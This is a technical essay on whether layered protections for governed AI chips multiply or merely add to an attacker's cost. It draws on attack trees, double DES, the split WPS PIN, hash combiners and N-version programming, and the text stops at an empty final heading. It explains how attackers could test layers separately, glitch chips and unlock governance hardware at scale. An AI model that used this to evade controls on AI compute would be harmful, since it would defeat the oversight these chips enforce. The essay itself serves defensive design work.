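# Layered protections on AI chips: do independent defences multiply an attacker's cost or only add to it?

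## What layered chip protection is and how its cost is counted

Layered protection means guarding one thing with several different barriers, so that an attacker who gets past the first still has to deal with the second. Security engineers call this defence in depth and use it almost everywhere, because hardly any single barrier is enough. Researchers now propose it for AI chips, the specialised processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models. A well-protected chip could enforce limits on its own use, or produce evidence of that use for an outsider, even if its owner wanted to evade both. How much the extra layers help depends partly on whether the costs of breaking each one multiply or only add up.

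### The chip and its layers

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists what a governed AI chip might do. It could confirm its rough location, keep a model's weights encrypted whenever they leave the device, or block large computations by anyone without a current licence. Two rival states could also use such chips to show each other that they trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without disclosing the actual figure.

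A layer is any one protection that the attacker must defeat. The lowest layer is the root of trust, the component whose keys and first code every later security check relies on. Secure boot relies on it to check start-up software when the chip powers up, and each piece runs only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check the device, which sends them a signed statement of its hardware and the software it is running. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's owner.

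*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes most of these protections on the Nvidia H100, a chip already used in data centres. The factory fuses keys into the silicon, secure boot verifies signed firmware, and an enclave on the server's main processor verifies the GPU's attestation reports. But Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who share machines, and Ansari quotes a RAND report's warning that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

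A sealed enclosure is a physical casing around the chip. A tamper-evident casing shows an inspector that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one reacts to the intrusion. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, survey ways to detect a breach, such as a mesh that senses intrusion or radio waves inside the box whose reflections change. The casing could respond by wiping the key that the GPU needs to start, blowing fuses, or igniting a thin reactive coating on the silicon. They call a measure "tamper-proof" if tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, and "tamper-resistant" if it prices out some attackers but not all. Engineers have little experience with such casings for AI hardware, which draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat. Much of the earlier research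 concerned smart cards and other low-power devices.

### Who attacks, and how many chips one attack opens

Most chip security protects an owner from outsiders, but the owner of a governed chip may be the attacker, and has physical possession, plenty of time and spare chips to ruin. Ansari sorts such attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. A firm would mostly look for flaws in firmware or licence checks. A non-state group could also use physical methods such as a glitch, which briefly disturbs a chip's power or clock to make it skip or corrupt a step. States have laboratories that can cut and rewire individual circuits.

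*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes as its main threat a secret, non-governmental, billion-dollar project to unlock chips at scale. Its harder case is a state working openly, possibly one involved in making the chips. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), FIPS 140-3, a widely used standard for cryptographic hardware, does not explicitly cover nation-state attackers, and leading firms would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop protection against them.

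Chips of one model share a design and usually much of their firmware, so a method that opens one is likely to work on the next. Smart card certifiers have long accounted for this. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a rulebook from the EU's cybersecurity agency, instructs test laboratories to score every attack in two parts. The identification cost covers discovering and developing a working attack the first time, including any equipment the attacker has to build. This work produces a script, a set of step-by-step instructions. The exploitation cost covers someone else using that script to apply the attack to each further device.

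ENISA awards no points for exploitation if the first attack extracts a master key common to every device, because the attack script already contains the key. At the other extreme, Ansari argues that rewiring thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor inserted at the design or factory stage, which would reach a whole production run. ENISA's scoring assumes that the first attacker shares everything, though ENISA concedes that rival criminal gangs may not. The assumption does hold for a government or company running its own unlocking programme.

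### What adds and what multiplies

The usual tool for combining these costs is the attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath. Some branches are alternatives: a thief can pick a safe's lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Others are joint requirements. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief has to listen in and also get the owner to say it. The cost of a joint requirement is the sum of the costs of its steps, and the cost of a set of alternatives is the cost of the cheapest one.

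If a chip has two layers of protection and there is no way round them, an attacker must break both. This requires a chain, meaning a sequence of breaks, one for each layer, that together defeat the device. Suppose the first break costs $20m to find and the second costs $30m. The costs add rather than multiply, so the chain costs $50m. A designer who wants the chain to cost $500m has to find layers whose separate costs add up to that amount.

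By contrast, probabilities of success multiply if the outcomes are independent. If a funded project has a 0.2 chance of breaking each of two layers, its chance of breaking both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in twenty-five, compared with one in five for a single layer.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, put both rules in general form. An attack is a set of basic steps. Its cost is the sum of the steps' costs, and the cost of attacking the system is the smallest such sum among all the attacks that work. For probability, they multiply along each attack and take the largest product. In their example a thief wants a PIN and can either steal a notebook, with a 0.07 chance, or carry out a two-step attack on encrypted transactions, with chances of 0.95 and 0.01. The second route comes to 0.0095, so the notebook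 is the likelier danger. (An attacker free to try both routes does a little better than either figure.) Other quantities follow rules of their own:

| Quantity | All steps needed | Any one route will do |
|---|---|---|
| Money | sum of the steps | cheapest route |
| Time, one step after another | sum of the steps | fastest route |
| Time, steps in parallel | longest step | fastest route |
| Skill | hardest step | least demanding route |
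| Chance of success, if independent | product of the steps | likeliest route |

The rows for time and skill should worry a chip designer. Separate teams can study two layers at once, so a second layer may cost the attacker more money but take hardly any more time. If both layers require the same kind of skill, an attacker who can break one already has the skill needed for the other.

ENISA scores attacks in a similar way. A step that takes three weeks to work out scores three points for time, while two such steps take six weeks and score five. Needing an expert scores five points however many steps require one, rising to seven only in special cases where the steps draw on strictly different fields. Laboratories normally treat the test benches for glitching a chip and for reading its power consumption as too alike to count as different equipment, so needing both adds a single point. The points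 are a coarse scale, with time bands that widen from an hour to months, and they are not dollar amounts. Still, a committee of people who attack chips professionally decided that a second obstacle of the same kind adds less than it would score alone.

Like probabilities, the number of possibilities an attacker has to search can multiply. A glitch works only at the right moment and strength. Suppose one setting in 1,000 defeats the first layer and one in 1,000 defeats the second. The attacker may have to try 1,000,000 combinations if the chip gives no sign of success until both settings are right, but 2,000 tries are enough if the first success is visible. Confirming that one layer is broken before breaking the others is called separate testing, and the exact results on combined ciphers depend on whether the attacker can do it.

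Whether the attacker can test each layer separately also determines whether multiplying the odds multiplies the cost. In a variant of the invented case, each try costs $20m at the first layer and $30m at the second, each has a 0.2 chance of success, and the attacker can try as often as the budget allows. An attacker who can recognise the first break and keep it needs five tries per layer on average, which cost $100m for the first layer and $150m for the second. The total of $250m is the sum of what the two layers would cost separately. If the first break is instead good for only one try at the second layer and has to be found afresh each time, the attacker needs an average of twenty-five tries at the first layer and five at the second, which cost $650m in total. Knowledge of a flaw normally stays useful unless the manufacturer repairs it, so a claim that identification costs multiply needs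 a specific reason to support it.

### The price of each further chip

A known break may still take work on every device, and there a second layer can do more. Let a chip cost c. The first step costs e1 and succeeds with probability s1, the second costs e2 and succeeds with probability s2, and a failure at either step destroys the chip. The attacker pays c + e1 for every chip that goes on the bench. A share s1 of the chips survives to the second step, so average spending per chip is c + e1 + s1·e2. A share s1·s2 comes out unlocked. Dividing the one by the other gives:

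expected cost per success = (c + e1)/(s1·s2) + e2/s2

In an invented example, a chip costs c = $30,000, each attempt on a layer costs e1 = e2 = $5,000, and the success rates are s1 = s2 = 0.5. The attacker uses up four chips on average for each success. Chips and first-layer attempts cost $140,000 and second-layer attempts cost $10,000, for a total of $150,000 per unlocked chip, compared with $70,000 for the first layer alone. With success rates of 0.1, the cost is $3.55m for both layers and $350,000 for the first alone.

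The costs multiply because failed attempts wreck chips. If a failed step left the chip intact and the attacker could repeat it, the costs would add, giving an expected total of c + e1/s1 + e2/s2, or $50,000 on the first set of numbers. This is a good argument for enclosures that destroy something when they detect an attack, but it weakens as success rates improve with practice. ENISA expects the script to include details such as the right timing and position for a glitch, which are what spending on identification pays for. At success rates of 0.9, the two-layer cost falls from $150,000 to about $49,000.

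The number of chips determines which of the two costs matters more. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that training a leading model typically takes more than 100,000 H100s. Attacking even 10,000 chips at $150,000 each would cost $1.5bn, thirty times the $50m spent discovering the hypothetical chain. If the chain instead yields a key shared by every chip, the attacker pays only the $50m, or $5,000 per chip across 10,000 chips.

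### Layers that block and layers that delay

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), a short mathematical paper from RAND, describes two uses of layers. In a blockade, the defender hopes that no attacker gets through every layer. In a delay strategy, the defender expects layers to fail and uses the time gained to find and remove the attacker.

For the blockade, let each of n layers fail against a given attacker with probability p, independently, and let there be N attackers. One attacker gets through with probability p^n, and the chance that at least one does is:

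L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With p = 0.2 and ten attackers, two layers leave a 34% chance of a breach and three layers leave 8%. Lohn finds the formula somewhat reassuring because the number of layers a defender needs grows much more slowly than the number of attackers. At p = 0.2, a defender facing ten times as many attackers needs only one or two more layers.

Extra layers protect less when they tend to fail together. Lohn accounts for this by multiplying by a dependence factor f for each layer after the first, so one attacker's chance of breaching all n layers is f^(n−1)·p^n, where p is the chance of breaching a single layer and f = 1 means the layers are independent. If p = 0.2 and f = 2, two layers give a chance of 0.08 instead of 0.04, and three give 0.032 instead of 0.008. If f = 5, the chance stays at 0.2 however many layers the designer adds.

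Lohn also finds that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among defences hurts. If hackers learn the same tricks, a barrier that stops one tends to stop the rest. I would hesitate to rely on this for chips.

In the model, each attacker tries to break every layer alone, but hackers who share techniques also share the breaks they find. If the ten teams pool their results, so that all of them can use a break found by any one, the probability that a given layer is broken is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, and the probability that both are broken is about 80%. If the teams work alone, the probability that at least one of them breaks both layers is 34%.

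In the delay strategy, the number of broken layers rises until the defender repairs them as fast as the attacker breaks them. It then levels off at the defender's time to detect and repair a break, divided by the attacker's time to find and break a layer. If the defender needs ten weeks and the attacker needs one, ten layers are broken at a time, so the defender needs more than ten in total. No layer has to be unbreakable, but the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers, and Lohn advises against playing "whack-a-mole" with many of them.

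Some attackers cover their tracks, so the defender can detect them only at the layer they are working on. The chance of passing all n layers unnoticed is then e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate of detection and τ is the time each layer takes. If detection takes twelve months on average and each layer takes six, the attacker has a 37% chance of passing two layers unnoticed and a 14% chance of passing four. Each layer adds six months to the attack and multiplies the chance of going unnoticed by about 0.61.

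The delay model fits poorly when a chip is in its owner's private laboratory. Nobody is watching, so λ is close to zero and extra months barely reduce the attacker's odds of success. Delay helps there only if the attacker faces a deadline. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware turnover could set one, because AI accelerators last around three years and attackers have to start again if each new generation repairs the flaws of the last. Inspections would also set a deadline, which is partly why Ansari prefers casings that leave evidence of an attack over trying to achieve perfect resistance.

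### The premises behind multiplication

Layers multiply an attacker's difficulty only if every route to the goal crosses every layer. A bypass is a route that avoids at least one of them. Schneier gives the example of PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about key length when an attacker could record their keystrokes instead. Chip protections can also be bypassed. A secure cryptoprocessor, a small separate component that stores keys and signs data, can work perfectly and still put a valid signature on false readings if someone has corrupted its input. In the invented case, a $10m bypass cuts the attacker's cost from $50m to $10m, and strengthening either layer doesn't raise it.

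The costs of breaking each layer can be added only if the breaks are also independent. A common weakness is a flaw, component, supplier or technique that lets one piece of work defeat several layers. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that adding can then overstate the attacker's cost. Suppose the first layer falls to step a, which costs 3, or step b, which costs 2, and the second falls to step b or to step c, which costs 4. Adding the cheapest break for each layer gives 2 + 2 = 4, but the true cost is 2 because step b breaks both. The error is easy to see in a small attack tree, but they prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard in general, which means no known method stays fast as such trees grow.

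Finally, the attacker must be unable to test the layers separately. O'Gara and colleagues propose protections that cross-check and trigger one another, so that attackers cannot take the system apart and study one piece at a time. ENISA includes this obstacle in its scoring. Its laboratories may use "open samples", which are chips with some protections turned off, to search for weak spots without risking the real device. An attack that depends on the most closely guarded of these samples earns nine extra points, as much as any single factor in the identification score. If a related product with fewer protections is sold publicly and serves the same purpose, the extra falls to two points, or to none once that product's usefulness is common knowledge.

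## Double encryption and split PINs: two locks that can be tested separately

Cryptographers can count exactly how many trials an attack needs, so they can tell whether a second layer multiplies the attacker's work or only adds to it. The best-known case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. DES encrypts 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key, which allows 2^56 possible keys, about 72 million billion. Critics soon worried that a rich attacker could try them all. An obvious remedy is to encrypt everything twice with two independent keys. An attacker who tried every combination of keys would need up to 2^112 trials, 2^56 times as many.

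### Meeting in the middle

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman pointed out in 1977 that the attacker doesn't have to try combinations of keys. Their meet-in-the-middle attack needs one message and its encrypted form. A toy cipher with two-digit keys can show how it works.

Let each message be a four-digit number. To encrypt it, add the key and write the result backwards. To decrypt, reverse the digits and subtract the key. Under a first key of 57, the message 1234 becomes 1291 and then 1921. Under a second key of 38, 1921 becomes 1959 and then 9591. The attacker knows that 1234 turned into 9591 but knows neither key, and proceeds as follows:

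1. Encrypt 1234 under each of the 100 possible first keys and store the results in a table. Key 00 gives 4321, key 01 gives 5321, and key 57 gives 1921.
2. Decrypt 9591 under each possible second key and look for the result in the table. Key 00 gives 1959 and key 01 gives 1958, neither of which is there. The first match comes when key 38 gives 1921.
3. Read off the two keys, 57 and 38.

This takes 139 operations and could never take more than 200, although there are 10,000 pairs of keys. The attacker saves so much work because they can compute the middle number from either end, which lets them work on each key separately.

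Against double DES, the table has 2^56 entries and the second step takes up to 2^56 decryptions, for a total of at most 2^57 operations. *Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications* (van Oorschot and Wiener, 1996) gives the average as 1.5 × 2^56. About 2^48 wrong pairs of keys also match by chance, because there are 2^112 pairs and only 2^64 possible blocks. Testing the candidates on a second known message eliminates almost all of the wrong pairs. The second key therefore at most doubles the computation.

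It has also created a need for storage. At 15 bytes per entry, the table would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Van Oorschot and Wiener assumed a memory price of $50 per megabyte, at which the table would have cost more than $50 trillion. They designed a machine that needs far less memory. Its processors follow long pseudo-random trails of trial encryptions and store only occasional points along them, which is enough to detect when two trails have merged. A $10m machine would find a double-DES key in four years on average, compared with 21 minutes for a single-DES key on a machine of the same price.

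In practice, the second key made the attack about 100,000 times slower. That is a large gain, but it is equivalent to only 17 extra bits of key, and the second key is 56 bits long. The gain comes from the price of memory, which the defender does not control, and it shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. Van Oorschot and Wiener calculate that four times the budget makes the attack eight times faster.

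A third independent key helps much more. The attacker can still meet in the middle, but one side now has two keys to search, which takes about 2^112 operations, as many as double encryption seemed to require. In *On the security of multiple encryption* (1981), Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman examined a version with three encryption steps but only two keys, the first of which is used again in the last step. An attacker who could choose the messages to be encrypted could break it with about 2^56 operations and as many words of memory. The attack was far from practical, but it showed that the third step added little when it reused a key.

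Double encryption gives more protection against attackers who stop before searching every key, an advantage that the operation count does not show. Aiello, Bellare and colleagues (1998) showed this in *Security Amplification by Composition*, assuming an ideal cipher, in which each key scrambles messages in its own random way. An attacker who performs t cipher computations breaks single encryption with a probability of at most t/2^56, and double encryption with a probability of at most the square of that, t²/2^112. After 2^45 computations, the limit is one in 2,048 for single encryption and about one in four million for double. But both limits reach 100% at 2^56 computations. The probabilities therefore multiply against an attacker who can complete only a fraction of the search, but the second key does little to hinder one who can complete all of it. The attackers that most concern designers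 of governed AI chips, such as states and billion-dollar projects, are closer to the second kind.

### A PIN in two halves

Someone attacking double DES can't tell that one key is right until both are, but many home routers sold around 2011 let attackers confirm one part of a secret before they had the rest. These routers used Wi-Fi Protected Setup, which the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry body, introduced in 2007. It let a device join a network if its user entered the eight-digit PIN on the router's label. The last digit is a checksum of the other seven, so there are 10 million possible PINs.

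Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, noticed that routers check the PIN in two halves. The connecting device proves that it knows the first four digits in one message and the last four in a later one. The router rejects the device as soon as either proof fails, so an attacker can tell from the timing which half was wrong. Finding the first half takes at most 10,000 guesses. The second half has only three free digits, so it takes at most 1,000 more. The attacker therefore needs at most 11,000 guesses, the sum of the two numbers. If the router checked the whole PIN at once, the maximum would be their product, 10 million.

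At 1.3 seconds per guess, 11,000 guesses take just under four hours, while 10 million would take about 150 days. Some of the routers Viehböck tested had no limit on failed guesses. He calculated that an hour's lock-out after every five failures would stretch the attack to 92 days. The same lock-out on an undivided PIN would stretch it to about 228 years. A lock-out adds to the average time per guess, so it delays attackers much less when they need few guesses.

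Malinen (2012) pointed out in *Hands-on*, a mailing-list post, that the WPS specification already described the risk of PIN guessing and a way to limit it, which some products ignored. Technicolor did lock its routers for five minutes after five failures, but found in its own test that an attacker could still try every PIN in just under eight days (CERT Coordination Center, *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability*, 2011).

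According to the slides *Offline bruteforce attack on WPS* (2014), the exchange of proofs lets each side detect an impostor, and it looks sound if a PIN allows only one try. But the PIN on a label never changes, so an attacker who has confirmed the first half can keep it and move on to the second.

### Two unrelated hash functions

Layers with nothing in common can still have this problem, as Joux showed in 2004 in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and an attacker breaks its collision resistance by finding two messages with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprint has 160 bits, trying random messages produces a collision after about 2^80 attempts. Some designers joined the outputs of two hash functions end to end, so that an attacker would need two messages that collide under both. The folklore was that this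 could multiply the two strengths, raising the number of attempts to 2^160.

Joux's attack works because most hash functions are iterated, meaning they process a message block by block and carry a running value from each block to the next. The attacker finds two first blocks that lead to the same running value, which takes about 2^80 attempts. Starting from that value, the attacker finds two second blocks that collide, which takes about 2^80 more. Either first block can go with either second block, so there are now four messages with the same fingerprint. After 80 rounds there are 2^80 such messages, for only 80 times the work of finding one collision. That is enough for two of them to collide by chance under the second function as well. The total is about 81 × 2^80 attempts, or roughly 2^86.

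The gain over a single function is a factor of about 80, where designers had hoped for 2^80. Joux proves that the attack works even if the second function is perfectly random and unrelated to the first. When the two functions differ in strength, the work required is roughly the sum of the work to break each one, with a modest factor on one of them, so the pair is little stronger than the stronger function alone. Unrelated designs prevent one flaw from breaking both functions, but an attacker can still finish the work on one function, store the results and use them against the other.

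### Hybrid key exchange as insurance

A forger still has to defeat both hash functions, which helps if one of them turns out to be badly broken. The slides *Generic Attacks on Hash Combiners* distinguish two reasons for combining schemes. One is robustness, meaning that the combination stays secure as long as any one part does. The other is amplification, meaning that it is more secure than its parts. Double DES and joined hash functions disappointed people who wanted amplification. Hybrid key exchange aims only for robustness, and has already proved useful.

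A browser and a website use key exchange to agree on a secret key over a public network. A large quantum computer would break the established method, X25519, so cryptographers have been developing replacements, but some of these newer methods may have undiscovered flaws. A hybrid runs an old and a new method and mixes both secrets into the final key, so an eavesdropper has to break both. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, tried this on real connections. ImperialViolet (2019), a blog by one of the engineers, describes a hybrid of X25519 and a new method called SIKE that some Chrome users received.

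In July 2022 the US standards agency NIST called SIKE "an attractive candidate for standardization". Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered keys for its smallest version, the one in the Chrome experiment, in about an hour on a single processor core. *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis* (Howe, Bindel and Manzano, 2022) reports that improved code soon cut this to 22 seconds. Services from Amazon and Microsoft also offered SIKE, but only alongside an established method, so the attack did not expose their users.

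Bernstein, a cryptographer, argues that the 2019 user data stayed secret only because the two companies had kept X25519. He was replying to a sceptic, Yoav Nir, who had written that hybrids make sense only for people who fear both kinds of failure and will bet against their happening together. That is a fair description of the bet, and in this case it succeeded because only SIKE failed. SIKE no longer adds any protection, so anyone who recorded those connections and one day has a quantum computer able to break X25519 will be able to read them.

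An attacker can work on the two exchanges one at a time, so the costs only add, but it is less likely that both exchanges will fail than that one will. Internet companies have found this extra protection worthwhile, and Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Key Agreement* lists a hybrid key exchange as enabled on essentially every domain the company serves. Signal applies the same reasoning to hardware in its key recovery, which splits a secret among enclaves from three vendors.

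### What a chip gives away

As with the routers, two layers on a chip only add to the attacker's work if the attacker can tell that the first is broken before breaking the second. Even without that sign, the attacker may be able to work backward through the second layer separately, as with double DES.

Owning sample chips usually makes one of these possible. A chip that passes its first check goes on to another step, such as loading the next piece of software. This takes time and power, which the owner can measure in a laboratory. Error codes and test ports may give the same information more directly. The owner can also learn by destroying a sample. Cutting open a tamper-responsive enclosure may erase the keys inside and make that chip unusable, but the owner can still study the security processor and use the findings on the next chip. Development boards and less protected sister products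 are even more convenient.

Samples also weaken lock-outs if the same answer works on every chip, as it may for the timing of a glitch, because the attacker can spread tries over many chips. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and destroys itself after five wrong tries, and the attacker needs to find two settings with 10,000 and 1,000 possibilities, like the halves of the router PIN. If the attacker can tell when the first setting is right, 11,000 tries use up at most 2,200 chips, which cost $66m. If the attacker can tell only when both are right, 10 million tries use up two million chips, which cost $60bn. If the secret differs from chip to chip, the attacker gets only five tries at each one.

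A designer who wants the larger figure has to keep the attacker from learning that the first layer has been broken. The chip could run all its checks before reporting a single result, taking the same time and showing the same activity whether or not an early check failed. It could also vary its internal timing at every start-up, so that a glitch that worked once would not work reliably the next time. The attacker would then have to search for the first break again for each attempt on the second layer. This matters for attacks such as the one on the Xbox One, which needed two glitches in one boot.

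The designer could also derive the chip's working key from secrets held in both layers, much as a hybrid does, so that one correct secret produces nothing recognisable without the other. A certificate or stored checksum for either secret would undo this by letting an attacker check that secret on its own. Both secrets also need to be long, because an attacker who can compute a shared intermediate value from both ends can still mount a meet-in-the-middle attack.

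These measures conflict with the needs of manufacturing and repair, because manufacturers need test access to find defective units and repair staff need to know which part has failed. The conflict is sharper if rival states are to rely on the same chips, because each will want its own experts to examine open samples before trusting the design. Secrecy about the first layer is also easy to lose, since one leaked development board or internal manual can give every later attacker the missing feedback. After such a leak, the effort of discovery falls back to the sum of the effort for each layer, so designers should plan around that sum.

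## Programs written by separate teams: an experiment on shared mistakes

An attacker can defeat two layers with a single piece of work if their builders made the same mistake. An obvious precaution is to have different teams build the layers and to keep the teams apart. Safety engineers call the software version of this N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978. Several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side on the same inputs, and the system compares their answers, usually by majority vote. By the mid-1980s Airbus used two separate programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

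Using separately written programs was appealing because, if two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual programs didn't need to be especially good, and one proposal was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists. But keeping teams apart does not guarantee that their programs fail independently, and nobody had yet designed an experiment to check whether they do.

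### A million tests of 27 programs

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students to write the same program separately, which produced nine versions at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The program, based on a task from an aerospace company, had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. It produced 241 yes-or-no results for each input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

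The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

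The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one program to fail, and two of those caused eight to fail.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If p1 to p27 are the programs' individual failure rates, the chance that none fails on a given input is P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p27). Let P1 be the chance that exactly one fails. The chance that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P0 − P1. With the observed rates, this predicts about 126 joint failures in a million inputs, a tenth of the actual number. To see whether luck could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

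z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where n is the number of inputs and K the number of joint failures. The result is the size of the gap in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the actual value was 100.51.

Programs written as far apart as Virginia and Irvine still failed on some of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson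 do not blame the specification for either mistake. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing catches one-off slips but misses shared misconceptions.

Extra versions still helped. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while the average majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, N-version programming may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. That description understates the seventeenfold improvement from voting, although independent failures would have given a 600-fold improvement.

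### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, disputed the finding, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics' main complaint was that students had written the programs casually, as coursework, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed far less often than those in UCLA's own earlier work. Their average failure rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen harder inputs. Experience did not protect people from shared mistakes either. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program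 by a student who had none.

The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson found no sign that UCLA had tested whether the failures were independent, and they argue that counting identical faults is the wrong test. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. They add that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the teams little room to differ. Their own specification was six pages long, and they deliberately left method out of it.

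The best evidence in their favour is a second experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A NASA-led group that included Kelly ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The experiment used a development method close to the one the critics recommended.

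Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if its programs make similar errors at the same time, because it can stop if they disagree. Knight and Leveson object that a system which produces no output has also failed. They are right about an aircraft, but it is often acceptable for a governed chip to stop, so Joseph's definition of failure suits it better. The choice of definition matters little when the programs check whether a licence is valid, because two programs that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same wrong answer.

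Both experiments used small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the problem they tested. They concluded that nobody should calculate reliability by assuming that versions fail independently, but they did not conclude that extra versions are useless.

### Why separate work fails together

Dave Eckhardt of NASA and his colleague L. D. Lee had already published a mathematical explanation in 1985. It rests on the "difficulty" of an input, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues call it in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004).

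Let θ(x) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams work without contact, so for that particular input their failures are independent and the chance that both programs fail is θ(x)². But the system has to cope with many inputs, and its overall chance of double failure is the average of θ² across them. The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, or Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives the Eckhardt-Lee result:

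P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected if the programs failed independently. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose θ is 0.01 for 90% of inputs and 0.5 for the remaining 10%. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, so independence predicts a double failure rate of 0.059², or about 0.0035. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 0.025, which is about seven times the prediction. The true rate is higher because, if the first program fails, there is an 85% chance that the input was in the hard 10%, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 6% to 43%.

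In this example, adding a third program only halves the risk, to about 0.0125, because each new program has an even chance of failing on the hard inputs. If the programs failed independently, the risk would be 0.0002. In Lohn's earlier model of layered defences, the dependence factor f is about 7 for this example.

Knight and Leveson's counts show how large the second term can be. Two programs picked at random from the 27 failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, and the square of the average failure rate accounts for only 0.5 of those. In this model, nearly all of the overlap comes from variation in difficulty between inputs. Shape of Code reports that language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment with them again. Extra versions won't fix the problem if every program a model writes is likely to fail on the same inputs.

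### Choosing methods that fail differently

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method needs its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. If the methods are the same, it becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If method B has the same 5.9% failure rate on every kind of input, the covariance is zero and the pair's double failure rate is 0.0035, the same as under independence, however uneven method A is. If method B is instead weak on a different 10% of inputs from method A, the covariance is negative and the double failure rate falls to about 0.0011, lower than under independence.

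Designers rarely know both functions. Bishop and colleagues had this problem with a nuclear reactor's protection system that had two channels, one of them containing software. They could estimate how often the hardware would fail in each kind of emergency, but they had only an average for the software. They therefore assumed the worst case, in which as much of the software's failure as possible falls on the emergencies that the other channel handles worst. In the invented example, one program's average of 0.059 would come entirely from the hard inputs, where the other fails half the time. The double failure rate is then at most 0.059 × 0.5, or about 0.03. A chip designer could do the same with a layer whose weak spots are unknown.

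Testing is unlikely to provide a better figure if the layers are strong. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Chip designers also have far fewer than a million trials to count, because expert attacks are expensive and rare.

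### Carrying the models over to security

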